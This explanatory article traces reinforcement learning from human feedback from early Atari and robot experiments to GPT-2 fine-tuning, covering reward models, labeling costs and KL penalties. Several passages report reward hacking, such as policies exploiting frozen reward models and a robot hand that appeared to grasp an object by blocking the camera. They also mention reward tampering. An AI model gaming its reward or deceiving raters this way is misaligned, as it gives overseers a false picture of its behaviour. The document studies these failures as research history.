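# Amortizing scarce human judgment with reward models and AI judges

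## Why human judgment is the scarce input, and how a model stretches it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems toward goals that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula. People compare a small sample of a system's outputs. Developers fit a second model to those comparisons, then use it to score the outputs that nobody has looked at. Christiano and colleagues tried this on game-playing and simulated robot agents in 2017, and it later became a standard stage in training chatbots. Developers use the second model mostly because collecting human judgments takes far more time and money than scoring outputs with a trained model.

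### Goals that come without a score

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program produces an output, the output receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. Researchers call the program being trained a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. Given a prompt, a chatbot's policy assigns a probability to every response it could write.

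Games have a built-in reward, because Atari games keep score and board games have winners. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that answering email or running a business has no built-in score. The goal exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the job done. Programmers can write a substitute measure, but such measures tend to fail when a system is optimized against them. BLEU, a formula for grading machine translations, tracks quality loosely, and the paper warns that optimizing it directly yields degenerate results. Code is a partial exception, since a computer can run it and check the result. But no objective test can show whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the people who now train AI systems. AI companies have paid professionals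 billions of dollars to write criteria for such work.

For goals like these, Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats people's preferences as the substitute for the missing formula. Raters usually give their preferences by comparing two outputs for the same prompt and picking the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer.

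The whole approach depends on an assumption that Leike and colleagues state explicitly, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome takes less effort than producing it. They note that judging a bare yes or no takes the same knowledge as answering the question, although asking for an explanation usually makes judging easier than answering.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is a network that gives any output a single number predicting how raters would rank it. Developers train it on comparisons, usually starting from a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. The language model has already learned much of how to represent text, which helps explain why a modest number of comparisons can be enough to train a useful reward model.

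A comparison contains no number, only a choice, so something has to connect the two. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden reward *r* and that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 2 and the Zuma answer a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and raters should pick the Ramaphosa answer about 73 times in 100. With equal rewards the chance is 0.5, and with a difference of 3 it is about 0.95. Fitting the reward model adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

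The formula allows for disagreement, so a rater who picks the lower-scoring answer does not contradict the model. A score has no meaning on its own because, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every reward leaves every probability unchanged. Since raters compare answers to the same prompt, the data can't show whether a 2 on one prompt is better than a 1 on another. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation of human preferences, which seems about right. It puts all raters on one scale, but Liu and colleagues stress that real feedback is subjective and varies from person to person.

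Once developers have a reward model, the simplest way to use it is best-of-n: draw *n* outputs from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. Either way, the outputs drift from what the policy originally produced, and researchers measure the drift with the KL divergence. It takes outputs from the new policy and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become:

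$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}\right]$$

Distance from the starting policy is measured in nats. A policy one nat away produces outputs that are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they were under the starting policy. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate this distance as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Best-of-16 therefore moves 1.8 nats, and moving 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws per prompt.

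An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade outputs. It does the same job as a reward model but may need no new human comparisons. The score that training optimizes is called the proxy reward, whether it comes from a reward model or an AI judge.

### One label, a hundred scores

Leike and colleagues gave the practical case for a reward model in 2018. Reinforcement learning needs so many trials that human feedback on every one is "usually not practical". Suppose a team training a chatbot can afford 20,000 human comparisons at about $1 each, but training will produce 2 million outputs that each need a reward. Having people rate the outputs in pairs would take a million comparisons and cost about $1 million, and it would show only whether each output won or lost against one other.

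So the team spends its $20,000 once, fits a reward model, and lets that model score everything. Accountants call this amortization: spreading a fixed cost over many uses. If the labels cost *F*, the model gives *N* scores, and running it once costs *c*, then each score costs

$$\frac{F}{N} + c$$

Here *F*/*N* is one cent, and each human label supports 100 scores. Doubling the outputs to 4 million would halve *F*/*N*. Raters see at most 40,000 outputs in the 20,000 comparisons, which is 2% of the number to be scored, so the remaining scores depend on how well the reward model generalizes.

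The $1 is at the low end of current prices. Lambert puts a human comparison at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI label at under a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimated $1.30 per sample by dividing what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers, at 2022 wages, by the number of samples it collected. Simpler labels cost less, as two studies of text classification show: *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on hate speech in TikTok comments, and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), on marking the opinions in a text.

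| One label | Human price | AI price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two responses | $1 or more, sometimes above $10 | under $0.01 | Lambert |
| Helpfulness comparison | about $1.30 | $0.010, including writing the conversation | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Summary comparison | about $1.30 | $0.019, including writing the text and summaries | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Hate-speech label | $0.083 | $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
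| Sentiment example, labeled by three crowdworkers | £0.41 | at most $0.0025 on the researchers' own hardware; about $0.36 from GPT-5.2 Pro | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |

The last row shows that an expensive commercial model can cost nearly as much as a crowd. Hiring experts instead of a crowd widens the gap. Recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, an attorney who took six minutes over each pair would cost $40 a comparison, and the invented team's 20,000 labels would cost $800,000. The market for this work is large. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce and grade training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), which relayed the figure from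 the company's financial documents. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the contractors.

Human judgment is scarce because collecting it takes time as well as money. Lambert describes a smaller contract for preference data, worth about $500,000, that delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers may have to throw out much of the early batches, and they must book specialists in fields such as mathematics weeks ahead.

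At under a cent a label, an AI judge could compare all million pairs for less than $10,000, half of what the team pays for its human labels. Lambert's reason for still paying people is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels tends to average out noise but doesn't remove bias, and the team can't detect that bias without some human judgments to compare against.

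### What gets lost in the stretching

When a factory amortizes a machine over many parts, the last part is about as good as the first. A reward model's scores may not stay as good with use, for three reasons.

Label noise enters before training starts. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that two of its authors judged the same 50 pairs of summaries and agreed on 60% of them, where coin flips would agree on about half. On helpfulness, they agreed on 80%. Fifty pairs is a small sample, but a reward model trained on labels like the summary ones has only a weak signal to learn from.

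Distribution shift is the difference between the outputs that people rated and the outputs that the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the rated sample, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even when they are far longer than any rater saw and the extra length no longer helps.

Some error also grows because of the optimization. A judge's random errors do limited damage if nobody acts on its scores, but best-of-n acts on them by keeping the highest-scoring output. That output can be good or just overrated, and a harder search turns up more overrated outputs. If the search is pushed far enough, the proxy reward keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

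The team could buy more labels to fight all this, but labels are what it lacks. Computing power is easier to come by, and *The Sweet Lesson*, a post on AI safety research, argues that solutions to AI safety should improve as compute grows. Can more compute make up for fewer labels? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a partial answer. In their model the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

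$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is how far, in nats, the policy may move from its start. While *K* is the smaller term, more optimization helps. Once *K* passes log *M*, the labels set a ceiling, and further optimization cannot raise it.

The ceiling rises slowly with more comparisons. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 raises √(log *M*) by about 3%, and going to 200,000 raises it by 11%. Buying more labels therefore helps little, and a team with only 20,000 is at a small disadvantage. The team can't use the formula to find exactly where to stop, because the full version replaces *M* with *pM*, where *p* reflects how far comparisons on one prompt inform another, and a real project does not know its *p*. The law also covers only one use of compute, optimizing harder against the reward. It does not rule out gains from a larger reward model or from an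 AI judge that brings in information the comparisons lack.

### Experiments with a stand-in for people

Aouad and colleagues tested their law with as many as 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, rather than people, supplied all the labels by choosing the winner of each pair. Smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, learned from those labels.

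This method comes from Gao and colleagues, and much of what researchers know about overoptimization depends on it. They wanted to measure how true quality changes as optimization continues. Using human raters would have required many new labels for every point on the curve, because the differences are small and individual choices are noisy. Instead, they treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth. Researchers call this score the gold reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, and the experimenters trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They could then compute both rewards for any output without more human labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends the analogy on the grounds that a small model imitating a large one resembles a language model imitating a human rater,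 who is more complex still.

The analogy leaves out several features of human feedback. Gao and colleagues had the gold model always mark the higher-scoring output as preferred, so their labels lacked the noise of human ones. Aouad and colleagues later added noise and found that the law held. A gap between what raters choose and what they want is harder to add. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball, but an experiment that defines the label as the truth cannot detect that kind of failure. They also warn that the proxy and gold models may be correlated. If both make the same mistakes, the proxy will look more reliable than it would against people. Their policies, from the GPT-3 generation, were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so they advise caution in extending the results to stronger systems.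 All of these omissions probably make the measured losses smaller than the real ones.

The gold model, like a proxy, can become unreliable on text unlike its training data. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of stories that people had posted to Reddit, treating the one with more votes as better. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used it to rate stories that policies wrote during training, which no Reddit voter had seen. Raychev and colleagues point out that the 79% agreement does not show that people would agree with the judge about these new stories. When they repeated part of the work with a different AI judge, the result was inconclusive.

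## The first full runs: game and robot agents trained on a few thousand comparisons, 2017–2018

Small systems were learning from human feedback well before 2017. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, in which a trainer watches a program and presses one key for good behavior and another for bad. The program fits a model of those key presses and takes whichever action the model rates highest. Nine people trained programs to play Tetris this way, and the programs cleared about 66 lines on average in their third game. No earlier program had learned that fast, though some cleared thousands of lines after far more practice. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, used rankings instead. After each attempt at a task, an expert says whether it beat the best attempt so far, and about 15 answers were enough on two small control problems.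 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used brief clips instead of full attempts and looked for situations in which candidate policies disagreed. In both ranking studies, a program gave the answers in place of a human expert.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) combined these ideas with deep neural networks and paid real people to answer the questions. The tasks were much harder because the simulated robots had dozens of moving parts to coordinate and the Atari policies received only screen pixels as input.

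### Three processes running at once

The policies never saw the score of the task they were learning. All their reward came from a reward model, which was learning at the same time. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model currently gives.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the policy's play and shows them to a person, who picks the better one.
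3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and its new scores go back to the policy.

The processes run asynchronously, so the reward keeps changing while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward. They also had to keep the environment from revealing the goal, so they blacked out the score on the Atari screen and removed rules that ended an episode when a robot fell over, since a policy could learn from those endings that falling is bad.

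Each clip lasted one to two seconds. Raters could choose either clip, call a tie, or say they couldn't tell, in which case the system discarded the pair. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip. The written instructions told contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the player had got into its situation. Contractors played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, and took three to five seconds on average to answer. Akrour and colleagues had asked about whole attempts. By switching to clips, Christiano and colleagues gathered about 100 times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human time.

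The reward model scores every moment of play, while a rater's answer covers a whole clip. Adding up the scores within each clip connects them:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t r(A_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t r(A_t)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t r(B_t)\right)}$$

Here *r*(*A*ₜ) is the reward for moment *t* of clip A. This is the Bradley–Terry model with totals in place of single rewards. An Atari clip had 25 time steps, so one answer helps set 50 rewards. It takes many overlapping answers to show which of the 50 mattered. If people keep preferring clips in which the ball gets past the opponent, the model can best predict their choices by giving that moment a high reward.

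When the gap between two clips is large, the formula implies that raters almost never choose wrongly, but people occasionally press the wrong key however easy the question is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which replaces *P* with 0.9*P* + 0.05. With a difference of 5 between the totals, the plain formula gives the better clip a 99.3% chance of winning and the adjusted one gives it 94.4%. The adjustment also limits the penalty a mistaken label can add during fitting. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. That probability can no longer fall below 0.05, so the penalty can't exceed about 3, whereas under the plain formula it has no upper limit.

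Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models to do the same job, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. The policy received the average of their normalized scores as its reward. To choose which pairs to show raters, the system drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most, on the theory that a rater's answer is most informative where the models disagree.

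Labeling was fastest at the start and then slowed. For Atari, raters first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy. After *T* frames of training, new questions came at a rate roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

so the rate had halved by 5 million frames and had dropped to a tenth by 45 million. The early labels give the policy a usable reward to begin with, and the later ones cover behavior that didn't exist at the start. In the Atari runs the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, which kept old clips from swamping the new ones.

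### What the comparisons bought

Christiano and colleagues compared labels from human raters with synthetic labels from a program that looked up both clips' true scores and always picked the higher-scoring clip. The built-in score served as the gold reward. Years later, language-model researchers had to train a large reward model to fill this role.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. Raters were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this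 guided learning better than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

The Atari games were harder. Human raters answered 5,500 questions on each of seven games, and their labels typically worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, often matching a synthetic set 40% smaller. In Pong and BeamRider, training on 3,300 synthetic labels worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. In Breakout and Space Invaders, synthetic labels never matched the true reward, though the policies still improved a lot. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the color of its blocks, the policy trained on human labels couldn't clear the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that Qbert clips are too confusing to judge in a second or two. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than the true reward, because a policy exploring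 at random hardly ever overtakes a car and raters gave credit for progress toward overtaking one. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between human and synthetic labels mean little.

The researchers also taught behaviors for which nobody had written a reward. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and an Enduro car learned to keep pace with the traffic from about 1,300. DeepMind (2017) announced that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough, including for new behaviors such as the backflip. But in the paper, the researchers gave the feedback for all three new behaviors, and contractors labeled most of the standard tasks. The backflip shows that the method needs few comparisons, but it is weaker evidence that non-experts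 could supply them.

In the 5,500 Atari comparisons, people saw 275,000 of the 50 million time steps of play, or 0.55%. The abstract that Christiano and colleagues published with the conference version gives a lower figure, about 0.1%.

According to a footnote in the paper, about 5,000 labels took five hours, which came to $36 at the US minimum wage. Training took a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor and cost about $25. Since computing cost nearly as much as labels, Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. That was true of their tasks, where each label cost less than one cent because a person can see in a few seconds whether a robot is moving to the right. At that price, the invented team's 20,000 comparisons would cost $144 instead of $20,000. The method became expensive when people had to read and check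 long answers.

### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the procedure one at a time and retrained with synthetic labels to see which parts mattered. Clip length mattered a great deal. With single frames instead of clips, the robotics policies would have needed many more comparisons to do as well. Raters need a moment to understand what they are seeing, so very short clips waste their time. Beyond a certain length, judging time grows in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips at which this proportional growth had begun.

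The researchers also tested whether comparisons work better than scores. In one variant, they trained the reward model on the exact total reward of each clip, which contains more information than a comparison. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robotics tasks. The rewards there varied widely in size, which made exact totals hard to predict, and predicting only which clip had the higher total avoids most of that difficulty. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. They asked people for comparisons mainly because they found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

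Choosing pairs by disagreement had mixed results, and on some tasks did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues called their measure of uncertainty crude, and later work on language models has returned to the problem with better measures.

In the most consequential test, the researchers changed only the timing of the labels, collecting all of them at the start of training. In Pong, some of the resulting policies learned to avoid losing points but never learned to win any. They repeated the same sequence of shots in extremely long rallies. An untrained player misses constantly and rarely scores, so the early clips probably taught the reward model much more about losing points than about winning them. Once the policy stopped missing, it was already getting all the reward that the model had learned to give.

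The rallies arose because the labels described a beginner's play, and the policy no longer played that way. Every label in that experiment was correct, so rater error wasn't the cause. The number of labels wasn't either, since the offline runs had 5,000 and the normal runs 5,500. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue during training. Researchers now call this online collection, and they call gathering every label beforehand offline collection. The same distribution shift affects language models.

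### Showing as well as judging

Online labels can't help if the policy never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must get through a long series of obstacles to earn any points, two clips of random play are usually equally bad. Each comparison also carries only about one bit of information, so a rater supplies just a few hundred bits an hour. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tried to solve both problems in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) by letting a person show the policy how to play before anyone judged it.

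An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games, or 12 to 84 minutes of play per game. The policy first learned to imitate the tester and then trained on comparisons much as before. Ibarz and colleagues tried four label budgets: 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In some runs they also generated labels automatically by pairing each clip from the first batch of comparisons with a clip of the tester's play and marking the tester's as better. A first batch of 500 human comparisons contains 1,000 clips, so it yielded 1,000 more labels without taking any more human time.

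Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Policies trained with demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons got a better result in even the worst of the nine games than the median for policies that had 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Without demonstrations, policies made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons they had. Demonstrations also helped a lot in Hero and Qbert, but little in most of the other games. They hurt performance in Enduro, because the tester played badly and the policy had to unlearn what it had imitated.

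Policies trained with about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and in Pong and Enduro policies outplayed the tester. The table shows average scores with all 6,800 labels, including automatic ones, next to those of the same algorithm trained on the game's own score.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
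| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The labels behind these scores were synthetic, so the gaps are not due to human mistakes. They arise partly because a comparison records only which clip is better, not by how much. The label is the same whether a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100. To learn that 100 is much better than 11, the reward model needs other pairs that link the two. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the comparisons did not convey how much more a player earns by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting, and the policy never learned to surface.

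Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble. In their tests, choosing questions by disagreement was no better than choosing at random, and it slowed the training of the reward model. Neither their paper nor the earlier one found a clear benefit from this method, the most sophisticated part of the original procedure.

### Mistaken labels and frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues also had contractors label all nine games, but their labels worked better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. One possible cause was careless mistakes, since the contractors chose the wrong clip in 5% to 10% of cases. To test this, the researchers added errors to the synthetic labels at various rates. Error rates like the contractors' made little difference in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

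Consistent mistakes probably did more harm than random ones. In Pong and Breakout, the contractor favored clips in which the player hit the ball over clips in which the player scored. The reward model learned this preference, and the policy sometimes learned to drop the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractor marked down clips in which the character died, which the game does not punish, and the policy became passive. The contractor also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the character headed in a promising direction, but the policy got stuck in repetitive, useless movements. In Pong, policies still did significantly better with the full set of human labels than with half of it.

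To test how far a finished reward model can be trusted, the researchers took the one from their most successful run on each game, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, as the reward model's score climbed while the game score collapsed. This is overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues later measured in language models.

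This result is more troubling than the Pong rallies, which came from a reward model that had seen only a beginner's play. These reward models had learned from an entire training run and had already guided one policy to success, but a new policy behaved differently and found high-scoring behavior that nobody had rated. When labeling continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops, because once an exploit became common in the policy's play, it started to appear in the clips and lost its comparisons. They concluded that having a person keep labeling during training effectively prevented such exploits in Atari games.

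That remedy works only if the rater notices the exploit. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences*, a post about the 2017 work, describes a robot hand that appeared to grasp an object but had only placed itself between the object and the camera. Raters who approved of those clips taught the reward model to value the trick, and more labels would have reinforced it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues for the raters, without changing the learning method.

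### From an experiment to a research program

Later in 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed reward modeling as a general way to make AI systems do what their users intend. The reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it, so developers can inspect the goal separately from the behavior. The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, and the researchers stressed that success was not guaranteed. They set aside the question of whose intentions a system should follow.

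Leike and colleagues expected five problems, several of which the Atari work had already run into: the limited number of labels a project can collect, the difference between rated and unrated behavior, and policies that exploit a faulty reward. They called the last of these possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. They also distinguished fooling the reward model from tampering with it, which means interfering with the code that computes the reward or with the feedback that trains the model. A more accurate reward model would not prevent tampering, and they proposed more secure software as the defense.

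The other two problems rarely arise in video games. One is that some outcomes, such as a robot injuring someone, are too harmful to happen even once, and feedback on past behavior comes too late to prevent them. The other is that a policy can fail to learn the behavior that a perfectly good reward model rewards, though Ibarz and colleagues had game results that fit this problem. Using comparisons alone, their learning algorithm scored about 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 paper's algorithm had scored 0, but it scored only 3,000 in Beamrider, where the earlier algorithm had scored 10,000. The two projects used nearly the same reward model and similar numbers of labels, so much of the difference probably came from the algorithm that trained the policy.

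Leike and colleagues listed ten approaches, starting with online feedback. They warned that having a person catch every exploit in time could become prohibitively expensive, and they hoped reward models would learn to estimate their own uncertainty and request labels when needed. They also suggested training other programs to look for weaknesses in the reward model, so that a person could review the failures and add them to the training data, though this would require still more labels.

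Their most ambitious proposal, recursive reward modeling, was meant for work that people cannot judge unaided. Someone training a system to write fantasy novels, for example, would have to read a whole novel for every label. Developers would first use ordinary human feedback to train assistants on easier jobs, such as summarizing the plot or checking the grammar. The assistants would then help a person judge the novel, and the system trained on those judgments could help people evaluate harder tasks. Each human judgment would support a growing share of the total evaluation. Leike and colleagues left open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow with each round or whether training could be set up to dampen them.

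## The first language models trained on human comparisons, 2019–2020

The Atari policies were trained from scratch. A policy that began by producing random words would almost never write a sentence worth judging, so applying the method to text required a better starting point. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of web pages. Their version had 774 million parameters and already wrote fairly fluent English, so it only had to learn from the comparisons which of its possible outputs people preferred.

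### Two copies of one network

The researchers started both the policy and the reward model from copies of GPT-2. They also tried using a single network for both, hoping this would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation by the policy. This failed because the amounts of data were so different. The policy trained on 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels. Repeating the labels enough to match the number of episodes would have made the reward model overfit. As a separate network, it trained on each label only once.

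Raters chose the best of four responses, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The formula for fitting the reward model extends Bradley–Terry to four:

$$P(b \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}$$

If the four responses have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, raters should choose the first about 53% of the time. Each choice shows that the rater preferred one response to the other three, but doesn't show how the rater would rank those three.

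### The penalty for drifting

A reward model trained on GPT-2's writing is reliable only for text that resembles it. To keep the policy from moving too far away, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *r* the reward model's score, π the policy and ρ the model it started from. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence of π from ρ, in nats, so training maximizes the average score minus β times this divergence.

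For news summaries, the researchers set β to 0.1. Suppose training makes each of the 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a summary 10% more probable. The probabilities multiply, so the whole summary becomes about 1,270 times as probable. The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 1,270, or about 0.71. This is substantial, because the researchers had scaled the rewards so that those for GPT-2's own responses had a standard deviation of 1.

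The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It reweights the starting model's responses according to their scores. If β is 0.1 and one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is multiplied by about 2.7. A response that has zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability after reweighting, however high its score.

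The KL penalty came from work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a network trained to continue melodies and used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory. The rules captured only part of what makes a melody good, and training on them could overwrite what the network had learned from real music. So the researchers kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalized KL divergence from it, an idea they adapted from control theory. They also used the method to generate drug-like molecules.

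In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to chatbots and explained it as two terms, log ρ − log π. The log ρ term rewards responses that are probable under the original model, which keeps the policy close to realistic text. The −log π term rewards variety, because chatbots tend to repeat a few dull replies. Instead of asking people to rate responses by hand, which doesn't scale, the project took its rewards from users' reactions, such as the sentiment of their replies and the length of the conversation.

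Ziegler and colleagues paid for explicit labels but kept the penalty for three reasons. It encourages variety, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. It was also part of the task in their style experiments, where raters judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

They also trained a policy to maximize an automatic measure of positive sentiment without the penalty for straying from natural language. It responded to three different prompts with the same gibberish, which included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The sentiment measure rated this 99.97% likely to be positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety produced more varied gibberish with about the same score, so encouraging variety wasn't enough, and the policy also had to stay close to natural language.

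### Five thousand labels for a change of style

In the style experiments, raters read a book excerpt and four short continuations. They chose the most positive and happy continuation for the sentiment task and the most vividly descriptive one for the description task. The researchers adjusted β automatically during training to keep the policy 10 nats from GPT-2 for sentiment and 6 nats for description.

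Raters preferred models trained on 5,000 labels, all on continuations from the untuned GPT-2, to the untuned model 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. Models trained on 20,000 labels were barely better, winning 52% and 53% of comparisons against the 5,000-label models. Collecting labels online, as the model trained, made no real difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the tasks needed so little data because pretrained language models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples.

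The researchers also trained a policy using an existing classifier of positive and negative Amazon reviews in place of human labels. Raters preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human labels in 77% of cases, probably because a happy passage in a novel has little in common with a favorable product review.

The 5,000 labels supported scores for 2 million episodes, or 400 scores per label. The hypothetical team's 20,000 labels would have been plenty for a job like this.

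### A summarizer that learned to copy

Summarization needed far more labels and gave a much less clear result. The researchers collected 60,000 four-way choices for each of two datasets: news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). In a final test, three raters judged each pair of summaries. The table shows how often the majority preferred the summary from the model trained on 60,000 labels.

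| Alternative | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the text, so it probably had not learned to summarize well. It copied 71% of its sentences on TL;DR and 98% on the news articles word for word from the source. It skipped greetings and other uninformative openings, but the untuned GPT-2 did too, so this doesn't show that the reward model had learned to recognize important content.

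Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and they told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the copier's TL;DR summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only claims the source supported. For the model trained on human-written summaries, the figures were 8 and 19. That model paraphrased more but often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly.

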